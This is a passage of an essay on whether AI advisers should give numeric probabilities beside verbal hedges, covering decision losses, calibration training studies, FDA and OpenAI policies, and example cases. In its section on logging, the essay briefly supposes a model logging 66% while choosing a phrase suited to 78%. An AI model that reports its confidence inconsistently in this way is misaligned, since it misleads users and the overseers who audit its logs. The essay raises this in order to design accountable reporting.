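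Teaching people the scale may not be enough either. The paper cites research on weather forecasters, who learn official meanings for their phrases but whose interpretations still vary with context as much as other people's.

### Printing the range beside the phrase

Brackets worked much better. The table shows the results with those of two climate studies by Budescu and colleagues, which used sentences from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports.

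| Reports and measure | Phrase alone | Link to the scale | Range in brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, overlap with official range | 32% | 39% | 66% |
| Intelligence, best guess inside official range | 59% | 64% | 82% |
| Climate, first study, overlap | not tested | 18.5% | 33.6% |
| Climate, first study, consistency rate | not tested | 27% | 40% |
| Climate, second study, best guess inside official range | 21% | 19% | 30% |

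Agreement was lower in the climate studies partly because the IPCC's ranges overlap. "Likely" means anything above 66%, so it includes all of "very likely", which means above 90%. A reader who sees "likely (>66%)" may not realise that the range runs to 100%. *Verbal probabilities* cites an experiment by Harris and others in which people's answers were less biased towards 50% when they saw both ends of the range. People's politics and beliefs about climate change also affected how they read the IPCC's phrases, and adding a range in brackets can do little to prevent that.

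Even with ODNI's simpler ranges, 18% of best guesses fell outside the range shown on the screen. Participants were asked what the authors meant, so those who guessed outside the range had overlooked or misunderstood the numbers rather than disagreed with the forecast. More numerate people kept closer to the scale, although the correlation was modest (0.25).

Suppose a reader stays inside the range given in brackets and is equally likely to settle on any number in it. Her readings then vary around the midpoint as the adviser's estimates do, so the interpretation loss equals the rounding loss, which averages 0.0033. The total is 0.0066, about a third of the loss without brackets. With $1 million at stake and evenly spread thresholds, that is $3,300 per decision instead of $9,700. The average loss would be higher if some readers ignored the brackets.

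### A range or a number?

ODNI's range shows which bin an estimate is in, but not where in the bin. A reader may also mistake "likely (55–80%)" for the adviser's margin of error, but the range only defines "likely" and stays the same however good the evidence is. An AI adviser that has already estimated 72% could print "likely (72%)", which is shorter and avoids both problems.

Human analysts have resisted putting numbers beside their words. From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit printed scores out of ten beside its phrases, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Barnes, who ran the trial, staff first objected that the numbers would look scientifically calculated, but they got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their own judgments. Rounding to the nearest tenth loses about 0.0008 Brier points if estimates are evenly spread, a quarter of the loss from ODNI's scale.

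Rounding the number can also help prevent false precision. As *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* explains, people tend to hear round numbers such as 50 as approximate and numbers such as 52 as exact. An adviser whose answers vary by several points when someone repeats the question could therefore say "likely, about 70%". That would leave the shop owner, whose threshold is exactly 70%, undecided, but a wrong choice costs her little when the probability is so close to her threshold.

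The word still influences readers even beside a number. In the intelligence experiment, people who saw the brackets still read "likely" and "unlikely" as more extreme than the official ranges. ODNI's scale would label a 40% chance "unlikely (40%)", but the average reader takes "unlikely" to mean about 19%. An adviser that prints both should choose words that most people would use for that number.

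### Rewarding a model for what its reader learns

Another approach is to train the model to write text that lets a reader make good forecasts. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated if its text enables a reader to make calibrated forecasts. Earlier researchers had applied the term to single claims. By judging the reader's forecasts, researchers can score a whole paragraph, which may contain a dozen claims with different degrees of confidence.

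Training starts with trivia questions that have known answers, such as which classic book has a boy hiding in a ship's barrel of apples. The model, Meta's Llama 2 7B, is asked only to write a paragraph about the book. In the first stage it writes eight paragraphs, and Anthropic's Claude 2 merges them into one, stating a confidence for each claim based on how many of the eight contain it. A claim that appears in six might get "75%" or "fairly sure". The researchers then train the model to write paragraphs like the merged ones in a single attempt.

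In the second stage, the model writes a paragraph and a simulated reader uses it to answer the original question. The reader is two language models, one that lists the answers the paragraph mentions and one that gives each a probability. The model's reward is the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct answer. (Smaller terms keep the probabilities adding up to one and stop the writing from drifting too far.) If the reader puts 75% on the correct answer, *Treasure Island*, the reward is −0.29, compared with −3.0 if it puts 5% on it.

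The logarithmic score is proper, so the expected reward is highest when the reader's forecast matches the true chances. It also penalises vagueness, which a calibration check would not detect. If a model makes equal numbers of 60% and 80% claims and calls them all "likely", which the reader takes to mean 70%, the average reward is 0.024 lower than if the wording had distinguished the two groups.

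One way to keep them apart is to write the numbers down, which is largely what Band and colleagues' method does. They acknowledge that many of the trained model's confidence statements are percentages. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, for example, the model estimates "with 75% confidence" that he worked for certain teams and "with 50% likelihood" that he designed cars for others.

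### What the guarantee covers

Band and colleagues use earlier results by Zhao and others to prove that if a reader's forecasts are calibrated, no rule for acting on them does better on average than choosing the action that looks best on each forecast. They also show that the reader can correctly calculate her average losses in advance.

Both results compare different ways of using the same forecast, but they don't show that the forecast contains all the information the model had. If a reader hears "likely" for both the 60% and the 80% claims and takes it as 70%, the guarantee holds in full, but the reader still has the rounding loss.

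The guarantee covers all decisions if every probability in the reader's forecast is calibrated. The experiments measured only whether the reader's favourite answer is right as often as she expects. Under this weaker form of calibration, the guarantee covers only a choice between giving an answer and saying "I don't know", with a fixed penalty for each kind of failure.

The shop owner's choice isn't of that kind. Suppose an adviser forecasts a late delivery at 72% and a punctual one at 72% equally often. The late forecasts come true 80% of the time and the punctual ones 64% of the time. The adviser passes the weaker test, because the answers it rates more likely are right 72% of the time overall. But the shop owner would underestimate the chance of a late delivery by 8 points in both cases.

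The guarantee also requires the actual reader's forecasts to be calibrated. Training achieves this, at best, for the simulated reader, so the guarantee extends to the shop owner only if she reads the text in much the same way. If the simulated reader takes "likely" as 80% and she takes it as 65%, the training will have fitted the words to a reader who interprets them differently from her. The researchers also told their readers, simulated and human, to ignore anything they already knew about the answer, which real users won't do.

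### How well did the simulated reader stand in for people?

Band and colleagues tested their model on people, who read paragraphs about 1,008 trivia questions. The readers' calibration error was 0.116 with the fully trained model and 0.163 with the model after only the first stage of training. With a comparison model trained only for accuracy, the error was 0.404, which was almost inevitable because that model expressed no doubt and was right about 60% of the time. The fully trained model was about as accurate, so its advantage came from expressing doubt.

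These people were chosen from 117 who tried a first test. Thirty-two passed, and the researchers kept the 15 who did best on a second. They later dropped five whose judgments had stopped agreeing with Claude's. The tests used deliberately unambiguous examples, so they selected people who could extract a stated percentage correctly. Even so, the remaining readers' confidence had a correlation of only 0.63 with that of Claude, which had supplied the simulated reader's training data. People agreed more with each other, with a correlation of 0.89 on a small sample that two people had both read.

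The calibration error also grew on unfamiliar subjects. With Claude as the reader, it rose from 0.108 on trivia to 0.213 on school science and 0.342 on biomedical questions. Even the smallest of these errors reduces decision value several times more than rounding to seven phrases does, and better wording can't help much when an adviser's underlying estimates are that far off.

### Teaching a model nine phrases

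In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) taught a model to express its confidence using a fixed list of phrases. They sampled ten of the model's answers to each of several thousand trivia questions, and defined its confidence in an answer as the share of its other answers that didn't contradict it. They then added one of nine phrases to the answers, from "impossible" for 0–10% confidence to "certain" for over 90%, and trained the model on the results.

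If every phrase had been used perfectly and estimates had been evenly spread, rounding to the nine phrases would have lost only 0.0011 Brier points, a third as much as rounding to ODNI's seven. The researchers scored the results for faithful calibration, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is the baseline for unrelated wording. The numerical version predicted its confidence directly as a number.

| Version | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
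|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, asked to express uncertainty | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Phrase woven into the answer | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Phrase added after the answer | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Number | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The numerical version therefore beat the best verbal one by only 0.01 to 0.03. If the model always chose the right phrase, a reader who read every phrase as the midpoint of its range would score about 0.97. Most of the shortfall must come from the model misjudging its own consistency, which affects both words and numbers.

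But OpenAI's GPT-5 interpreted the phrases, using examples of what they meant. Its readings closely matched the researchers' own, which followed a published table of meanings. The numerical version produced a number instead of a sentence, so it needed no reader. The comparison shows that little is lost by using words when the reader has been told what they mean. When the researchers replaced the nine phrases with others, including "reasonably possible" for 55–70%, and changed GPT-5's examples to match, the score was 0.80. People who hadn't been told the meanings would be unlikely to do as well, because they differ so much in how they read "possible".

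They might also find the answers strange. With the phrase added, about a third of the model's PopQA answers used "impossible". Asked who directed a film, the model would name someone and add that it was impossible that this person had directed it. An ordinary reader would learn more from "I don't know". Because the score doesn't depend on whether an answer is true, a model that always gives the same wrong answer should call it "certain".

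### Is the transfer nearly lossless?

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) report "near-lossless information transfer" from a number into words. Their system rewrites a finished answer, so it works without retraining the model. It first estimates the model's confidence, for example by asking the same question 20 times and finding the share of answers with the most common meaning. It corrects that estimate using earlier questions with known answers. It then searches a list of hedging expressions for the five whose usual readings are closest to the corrected estimate, and another model rewrites the answer using them as a guide.

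The claim rests on a rank correlation above 0.9 between the corrected estimate and the confidence readers inferred from the rewritten text. A rank correlation measures only how well the order is preserved. If readers interpreted wording meant to convey 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% as 50%, 55%, 60% and 65%, the correlation would be 1, but the shop owner would never buy a backup.

The paper's calibration figures suggest that the rewriting lost some information. When the system used agreement among the 20 answers, the corrected estimates had an average calibration error of 0.060, compared with about 0.15 for the rewritten text across the same models and sets of questions. The rewriting still helped, because the error in the original answers was much higher.

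Three small language models read the answers, and the same three had supplied the usual readings in the list. The test therefore largely measured whether they read an expression in an answer the same way they had read it before. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with people's ratings on a separate set of sentences, but no people read the rewritten answers.

The list records how widely the readings of each expression vary, as well as their average, and this could be useful elsewhere. Yeh and colleagues look for an expression whose spread matches the spread in the model's confidence estimate. Someone making a decision would be better served by the expression with the narrowest spread around the right number, since variation between readers adds directly to the loss.

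### A vocabulary for each reader

If people attach different numbers to "likely", an adviser could learn what each person means by such words and choose its own to match. It might ask the shop owner what a few phrases mean to her, then describe an estimate of 72% as "quite likely" to her and "likely" to someone else. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* recommends adapting expressions to the user, but nobody seems to have tested whether this improves decisions.

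The adviser would first have to be consistent, because a user can't learn what a model means by "likely" if the meaning depends on the conversation. The same paper describes a test in which six commercial models answered the same 250 trivia questions while playing different roles, such as an employee impressing a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. As the roles changed, the models switched between words and numbers, and the match between their confidence and their accuracy varied widely.

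The paper also suggests taking account of the user's tolerance for risk. This would be a mistake if it changed the probability she hears, because her action threshold already reflects her caution. If the adviser also makes the danger sound more likely, her caution will be counted twice.

Even with a perfect personal vocabulary, rounding loses some decision value. *Verbal probabilities* notes that people asked to come up with probability phrases usually produce only five or six. With six phrases that each cover an equal range of probabilities, the loss is 0.0023, or about $1,150 on a $1 million decision. If the shop owner forwards the adviser's message to her business partner, he will also interpret the phrases in his own way.

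### Comparing the methods

The figures below assume evenly spread estimates and an adviser that chooses its phrases correctly.

| Method | Rounding loss | Interpretation loss | Added length | Burden on the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI phrase alone | 0.0033 | 0.0162 | none | guessing the meaning |
| Phrase with a link to the scale | 0.0033 | slightly lower | a link | looking up phrases |
| Phrase with its range | 0.0033 | about 0.0033 for readers who stay in the range | two numbers | reading a range |
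| Phrase with the estimate | almost none | small if she reads the number | one number | reading a percentage |
| Text trained on a simulated reader | small where it gives percentages | depends on how closely she resembles that reader | a statement for each claim | following many statements |
| Nine trained phrases | 0.0011 | untested on ordinary readers | a phrase for each answer | learning the list |
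| Six phrases adapted to the reader | 0.0023 | lower if she is consistent, but untested | none | answering questions beforehand |

Giving the estimate alongside the phrase loses the least decision value and adds very little text. It keeps whatever the phrase contributes, and a reader who dislikes percentages can still use the phrase. The methods that rely on words alone all require the adviser to know the number before choosing a phrase, so leaving the number out saves the adviser no work.

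Length becomes a problem when an answer contains many uncertain claims. In the Rory Byrne biography, six of the seven sentences state a level of confidence, so the text is tiring to read and the doubts that matter are hard to pick out. The shop owner may ask her adviser for a page about her courier, but her decision depends on one probability, the chance that today's delivery will be late.

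## When should an AI adviser have to give a number?

Requiring a number for every uncertain claim would make long answers tiring to read, but narrower rules are possible. They differ in how much lost decision value they would recover and whether anyone could score the adviser afterwards.

| Requirement | Loss recovered for the reader | Can anyone score the adviser? |
|---|---|---|
| A number in every answer | nearly all, if she reads it | yes |
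| A number beside each probability phrase | nearly all, wherever the adviser uses a phrase | yes, for those claims |
| A number on request | depends on how often people ask | only where people asked |
| A number logged but not shown | none directly | yes |

People may seldom ask for a number, even if they have a right to one. In the experiment on intelligence reports, participants who could open a scale with one click looked up only about one phrase in eight. If users asked for numbers that rarely, a right to ask would recover about $1,200 of the $9,700 lost per $1 million decision when readers have to guess what phrases mean. People with a lot at stake would probably ask more often, but only if they realised the adviser had a more precise estimate.

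A rule that requires a number beside each probability phrase has a loophole. An adviser that says "the delivery will be late" has used no such phrase, so it wouldn't have to give the shop owner a number. The rule would have to cover flat predictions too, or it would reward advisers for sounding certain.

Logging a number lets developers find and correct errors that would affect later readers, though it doesn't help the current one. The adviser has to base its phrase on the logged number. If the developer asks for the number and the phrase separately, the model might log 66% but choose a phrase that suits 78%.

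### What existing rules ask for

Most existing rules, such as ODNI's scale and those for European medicine leaflets, standardise words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also has a list of phrases, but in its guidance it prefers authors to give a numerical range or a full probability distribution where the evidence supports one.

Other official practice in the US has been vaguer. Friedman and colleagues note that from 2003 to 2011 the Department of Homeland Security used a colour-coded scale to tell the public how likely terrorism was. Under US military doctrine, planners are supposed to find the course of action with the least risk, but not necessarily to state what that risk is.

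The EU's AI Act will require companies that provide high-risk AI systems to declare each system's accuracy in the instructions for use. This figure describes the system as a whole, so a user who knows that a system is right 90% of the time still can't tell whether a particular answer is 60% or 99% likely to be right.

In American medicine, giving a probability has sometimes subjected software to more regulation. Software that helps diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, and its maker may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. A 2016 law exempts software for health professionals if it meets four criteria. One is that the software supports the professional's decision with recommendations, and the FDA interprets this as excluding software that gives a specific diagnosis or instruction.

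In 2022, FDA decided that a risk probability or risk score for a particular disease was too specific to meet this criterion, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. A developer could therefore avoid regulation if its software listed possible diagnoses, but not if it also gave the likelihood of each. Replacing the percentage with words wouldn't have helped, because FDA took the same view of software that reported that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease.

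FDA deleted that passage in January 2026. In its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA says it won't enforce the device rules against certain software that gives a single answer, though the guidance still doesn't say that such software meets the criterion. One example is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Another estimates the chance of death within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant.

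The cardiovascular software is still regulated if it predicts events in the next 24 hours or uses genetic data that nobody has shown to be relevant. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that developers can't tell how far ahead a prediction must be to avoid regulation, and that FDA has kept the power to change its policy. A developer who adds a probability therefore still takes some legal risk, though less than in 2022. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients counts as a device whether or not it gives a number, although FDA leaves some of these products unregulated under other policies.

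Under FDA's guidance, software may give a doctor a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". On ODNI's scale that would mean 5–20%, but FDA gives no range, so a developer whose software puts the alternatives at 10% has to guess whether it qualifies.

### What AI companies tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026), has the clearest rule in favour of words. Under this rule, models should express uncertainty in conversational language and avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless the user or developer explicitly asks for them. The suggested wording includes "I think", "I believe" and "it might be", without a probability range for any of them.

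That version dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, and the summaries of those changes don't mention this rule.

The rule is only a default, so a company that builds a delivery adviser on one of OpenAI's models, or the shop owner who uses it, can tell it to give percentages. There is a reasonable case for the rule, since chatbots' stated percentages have been so poor on quiz questions. But it is in some tension with other parts of the same document. OpenAI says that a model should communicate uncertainty whenever this would or should influence what the user does, and be more explicit when the stakes are high. It also counts withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as a form of lying. The shop owner can't tell from "I think it will be late" whether the estimated probability is above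 or below her threshold.

OpenAI's default allows a model to give a numerical range for an uncertain quantity, but not a number for how likely its answer is to be right. For example, if a user asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, the model may answer "over 100" or "100–150", but it shouldn't say exactly 127.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's guidance for its models, includes being "calibrated" as part of honesty, as the blogger Zvi notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. But an adviser can be perfectly calibrated and still use coarse phrases, so this doesn't settle the choice between words and numbers.

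### Holding an adviser to its record

Apart from a number's value to its reader, the best argument for requiring one is that outsiders can check it. Suppose an adviser gives each of 100 unrelated deliveries a 70% chance of being late, and 58 are late. If 70% were right, 58 or fewer would be late less than 1% of the time, so the adviser is almost certainly overestimating. If it had called all 100 "likely" to be late, its maker could reply that 58% is within ODNI's range for the word. If it had said "I think they'll be late", there would be no range to check the result against.

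The way people score an adviser affects what it learns to tell them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*, most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", which encourages models to guess. OpenAI has proposed penalising wrong answers but not "I don't know", so that a model answers only when it is confident enough. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, answering raises its expected score only when it is more than 75% sure. This would discourage wild guesses, but the model would answer whether it was 76% or 99% sure, and it would gain nothing by telling the user which.

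The *Model Spec* ranks outcomes in a similar way. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Suppose these are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −3 points. A model would then do best to give no answer when its chance of being right is below 50%, hedge from 50% to 67%, and answer confidently above that. Different points would move the boundaries, but the model would still have only three ways to respond. To reward a model for distinguishing 72% from 99%, developers need a score that uses the probability itself, such as the Brier score.

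Scoring also requires outcomes, which an adviser often doesn't learn. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 deliveries a 10% chance of being late, and exactly 100 are late. Half the customers with late deliveries complain, but only a tenth of the others report that theirs came on time. The log then contains 50 late deliveries and 90 on-time ones, a late rate of 36%, so the 10% forecast looks far too low even though it was correct. Courier records would avoid this problem because they cover every delivery.

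Advice can also change the event it is about. If an adviser puts the chance of a boiler failing this winter at 40%, and the owner has it serviced, a winter without a failure is weak evidence about whether 40% was right. Delivery forecasts are easier to check, because buying a backup doesn't affect when the courier arrives. When advice affects the outcome, evaluators need cases in which nobody acted on the forecast, or a comparison between people who received the advice and similar people who didn't.

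Before the outcome is known, the log has to contain the event, the deadline, the probability and the words the user saw. Someone other than the adviser's maker should be able to inspect the log, because the company could otherwise publish results only from the months when its adviser did well.

### False precision and how to avoid it

The US National Intelligence Council made the usual objection to numbers in 2007, saying that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend", according to Friedman and colleagues. They trace an older version to the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who thought probability estimates had no real value unless they came from plenty of reliable data.

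Lewis accepts part of the objection. If one in seven of his patients recovered with a new treatment, he wouldn't report a recovery rate of 14.285%. But he thinks rounding is a bad way to express doubt, because the listener can't tell how much doubt there is. "Roughly 1,000" could mean the speaker is unsure of the last digit or of all of them. And sometimes people who give a round number mean exactly that number.

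His alternative is to give the unrounded estimate and add how resilient it is, meaning how much it would be likely to change with more evidence or thought. Someone might put the chance of a famine at 12% and add that she would expect her estimate to move by 6 percentage points if she spent another five hours on the question. Or she could say where she thinks a better forecaster's estimate would fall. Either way, the reader gets the 12% and also learns how unsettled the estimate is, which "fairly unlikely" was supposed to hint at.

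This would distinguish the fair coin's 50% from a 50% based on almost no evidence. Lewis might say there is a 50% chance that it is before noon in a town he has never heard of, but a few seconds online would move his estimate close to 0 or 100%, so a user should look it up.

A statement of resilience can also be given a dollar value. Suppose the adviser gives the shop owner 72% and adds that another hour of research would move the estimate to either 66% or 78%, with equal probability. At 78% she would still buy the backup. At 66% she wouldn't, and would save $40 on average, because the backup costs $700 and the expected loss without it is $660. The research has an even chance of saving her $40, so it is worth up to $20. If the adviser had said that research would move the estimate by only one point, she could skip the research, because she would buy the backup either way.

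These statements have to be consistent with the estimate. Lewis gives the example of a 37% guess that an hour's thought might double or halve. If those are the only possibilities, the new estimate will be 74% or 18.5%, and the fall must be twice as likely as the rise. Otherwise the probability-weighted average of the two wouldn't be 37%, and the forecaster should already have changed her number.

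Developers can check claims about how far more research would move an estimate more easily for an AI adviser than for a human one. They can record the AI's estimates after one minute of searching, let it continue for an hour, and see whether the estimates move as far as it predicted. Just asking the same question again doesn't test this, because a model's answers can vary by several points without any new evidence.

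Resilience doesn't guarantee calibration, though. An adviser that says 95% after a minute and 95% after an hour has a resilient estimate, even if such events happen only 80% of the time. Lewis also reports no experiment on how readers understand these statements. Someone who hears "12%, but this could move by 6 points" may act on 18% to be safe, even if her threshold already accounts for her caution.

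### Anchoring, liability and vague questions

Critics also worry that people who see a number will stay too close to it when they form their own judgment. A doctor who reads "72%" before examining a patient may give too little weight to what she finds. The FDA describes a broader problem, automation bias, in which people rely too much on an automated suggestion. They may follow bad advice, or fail to act because the system didn't prompt them, and the problem gets worse when they have little time.

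Using words instead of a number doesn't remove this danger, since a doctor can also give too much weight to "probably malignant". It is better to have her record her own estimate before she sees the adviser's. This matters only for someone who has evidence of her own. The shop owner knows nothing about today's traffic, so she should stay close to a well-tested 72%.

Companies may fear that a number will be used against them in court. An adviser that said "95%" shortly before a disaster looks worse than one that said "probably", and a jury may not recognize that a single failure is consistent with 95%. A logged record could also help claimants if it showed that the adviser had been overconfident for months. Such evidence is bad for the company, but providing it is one of the ways a record benefits everyone else. Lawmakers could reduce the unfair part of the risk by protecting companies with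 good records from claims based on a single miss.

A harder objection is that many questions are too vague for a percentage. If the shop owner asks whether a new courier is reliable, "80%" means nothing until someone defines "reliable". OpenAI tells its models to ask for clarification or state their assumptions when a request is ambiguous. An adviser could do that here by defining "reliable" as delivering at least 95% of her parcels on time over the next six months, then giving the probability of that.

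This can go wrong if the measurable question replaces the one she cares about. For example, the courier could deliver on time and still break half the parcels. If no checkable event closely matches what the user wants to know, nobody could score the number an adviser was required to give, so the adviser should explain its reasons in words instead.

### When does a number pay for itself?

A requirement makes sense when the value of the number to its readers exceeds the cost of providing it. In symbols, the condition is

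L × (*W* − *D*) > *A* + *T*/*N*

Here *L* is the amount at stake in one decision. *W* is the reader's expected regret per dollar at stake if she gets words, and *D* is the same quantity if she gets digits, both compared with acting on the true chance. *A* is the cost of adding the number to one answer, mostly the reader's time. *T* is the cost of testing and recalibrating the adviser, and *N* is the number of answers that share this cost.

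Suppose a well-calibrated adviser uses ODNI's phrases, its readers have never seen the scale, and their thresholds are spread evenly. Expected regret is then half the average squared error in the probability they act on, so *W* is about 0.0098. If readers act on the number as given, *D* is close to zero. Two seconds of reading costs about 1 cent for someone whose time is worth $18 an hour. If testing costs $1 million and covers 10 million answers, it adds 10 cents per answer, and giving a number is worth the cost once about $11 is at stake. If the same testing covers only 1,000 answers, about $100,000 must be at stake in each.

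High stakes and repeated use therefore both favour requiring a number, because they make the cost of testing small relative to the benefit. Reading time hardly matters unless an answer contains many numbers.

If the adviser knows the user's threshold and recommends the right action, *W* is close to zero for that decision, so a number adds little. The case for giving a number is much stronger when the threshold is unknown, differs between readers or may change.

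An adviser's bad estimates can make *D* larger than *W*, so that giving the number does harm. A reader who believed Gemini 3.1 Pro's 100% on quiz questions, when the true figure was 79%, would have a squared error of 0.044. If the model had said "almost certain" instead, readers like those in Kucharski's quiz would have taken it to mean 94% on average, with a squared error of about 0.026, including the variation between readers. With $1 million at stake, the number would cost its reader about $9,100 more than the phrase.

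The phrase does better only because readers discount it, which happens to offset some of the overconfidence. The best answer in Gemini's case would have been 79%. Words are not better than numbers in general when estimates are bad. If an adviser gives 40% to events that happen 20% of the time, a phrase that readers take to mean 40% misleads them just as much as the number would, and differences in how readers interpret the phrase add further error.

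So an untested adviser should log its numbers before it has to show them. Once it has a track record on questions like those its users ask, its developer can recalibrate it and show the corrected numbers. A good record on elections wouldn't be enough for a medical adviser. Users who ask for a number in the meantime should get one and be told plainly that nobody has checked how accurate such numbers are.

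### A casual question

Someone at dinner asks a chatbot how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age. Nothing depends on the answer, so L is close to zero and there is no threshold to cross. Even if a dollar depended on it, including a probability would be worth about a cent, roughly the value of the time she would spend reading it.

OpenAI's default works well for a user who wants to know about the animals rather than the chatbot. "Estimates suggest 100–150" is more informative to her than "127, with 30% confidence". If she is writing a textbook and needs to decide whether to spend a day checking the figure, she can ask how sure the chatbot is, so it only needs to give a probability on request.

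### A patient choosing a treatment

A patient with back pain wants to know whether to have an operation. The adviser estimates that she has a 72% chance of recovering within a year if she has it and a 60% chance if she doesn't. On ODNI's scale, recovery is "likely" in both cases, so she can't tell from that word that the adviser expects the operation to raise her chance of recovery by 12 percentage points.

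The operation raises her chance of recovery by 12 percentage points. It is worth having if she weighs its pain and risks at less than 12% of the value she places on recovering. Suppose she puts them at 5%. If she hears that recovery is "likely" both with and without the operation, concludes that it makes no difference and declines it, her regret is 7% of the value of a recovery. Another patient, who puts the pain and risks at 20%, should decline anyway. The adviser can't choose for both of them without knowing how they feel about surgery, and one of them may not know how she feels until she sees the numbers.

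Here the adviser should have to put a number beside each phrase for every option, and say what counts as recovery and over what period. It should also combine several answers before reporting them. If a single answer typically varies by 6 points, the difference between two separate answers varies by about 8.5, which is not much less than the 12-point benefit.

The main obstacle is the cost of testing. Developers would need results from comparable groups of patients like her who did and did not have the operation. An adviser without such evidence should tell her so and suggest that she ask her surgeon for an estimate from a tested prediction tool. Regulation is a weaker reason to leave out the number, because the FDA already counts software that recommends treatments to patients as a device, whether it uses words or numbers.

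### A firm insuring against a rare failure

A factory would lose $50 million if its main turbine failed. A year's insurance costs $400,000, so if the factory cares only about its average costs, it should buy the insurance when the chance of failure that year is above 0.8%. The adviser estimates the chance at 0.5% and says there is "almost no chance" of failure.

At least nine in ten of the people in Kucharski's quiz took the phrase to mean 1% or more. A manager who read it that way would buy the insurance, even though the phrase sounds like advice not to. She would pay $400,000 to avoid an expected loss of $250,000, for a regret of $150,000. Telling her "one in 200" would help, but giving her ODNI's range would not, because it starts at 1%.

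The estimate's resilience, or how well it would hold up to new evidence, matters almost as much as the estimate. Suppose the adviser adds that an inspection would either double the estimate to 1% or halve it to 0.25%. Given the current estimate of 0.5%, the probability of doubling is one third and the probability of halving is two thirds. At 1%, insurance would save the firm $100,000 on average, so the inspection is worth up to about $33,000. The manager couldn't work this out from "almost no chance", or from "0.5%" alone.

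One factory can't test such a forecast, because a turbine with a 0.5% annual risk of failure would usually run for its whole life without failing. A manufacturer with 2,000 similar turbines could test it, because it would expect about 10 failures in a year if the risk was 0.5% and about 20 if it was 1%, and chance would typically shift these totals by only three to five. An adviser that draws on records from many machines should therefore have to give a number and disclose how many failures it is based on. If an adviser has only general knowledge of turbines, "one in 200" is still more useful than the phrase, but the firm should expect an inspection to change that estimate a lot.

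### An AI agent reporting to another agent

A planning agent is deciding whether to launch a product next Monday. The launch needs parts from three suppliers, and the agent has been told to go ahead only if the chance that all three sets arrive on time is better than even. Three other agents, one for each supplier, report that their supplier is "likely" to deliver on time.

If the suppliers' delays are unrelated, the chance that all the parts arrive is the product of the three probabilities. ODNI defines "likely" as 55% to 80%, so the product could be between 17% and 51%. The planning agent uses the midpoint of ODNI's range, 67.5%, for each supplier, gets 31%, and postpones the launch. If each of the other agents had estimated 80%, the chance was actually 51%, and the planning agent should have gone ahead. Each phrase was accurate and the planning agent knew the official range, but the error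 grew when it combined the three reports.

Agents should have to include a probability in every forecast they send to one another, even if the last agent writes to its user in words. This requirement has almost no drawbacks, because a probability takes only a few characters and no person has to read it. The agents can also log their forecasts and the outcomes automatically, which spreads the work of testing over a very large number of messages.

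Agents that report a probability should also send the event it refers to and the evidence behind it. If all three suppliers ship through the same port, a strike there would delay everything at once, and multiplying the probabilities would be wrong. In the extreme case where the parts either all arrive on time or all arrive late, the chance that they all arrive on time is 80%, not the 51% that multiplying gives. The planning agent can make that correction only if the reports mention the port.
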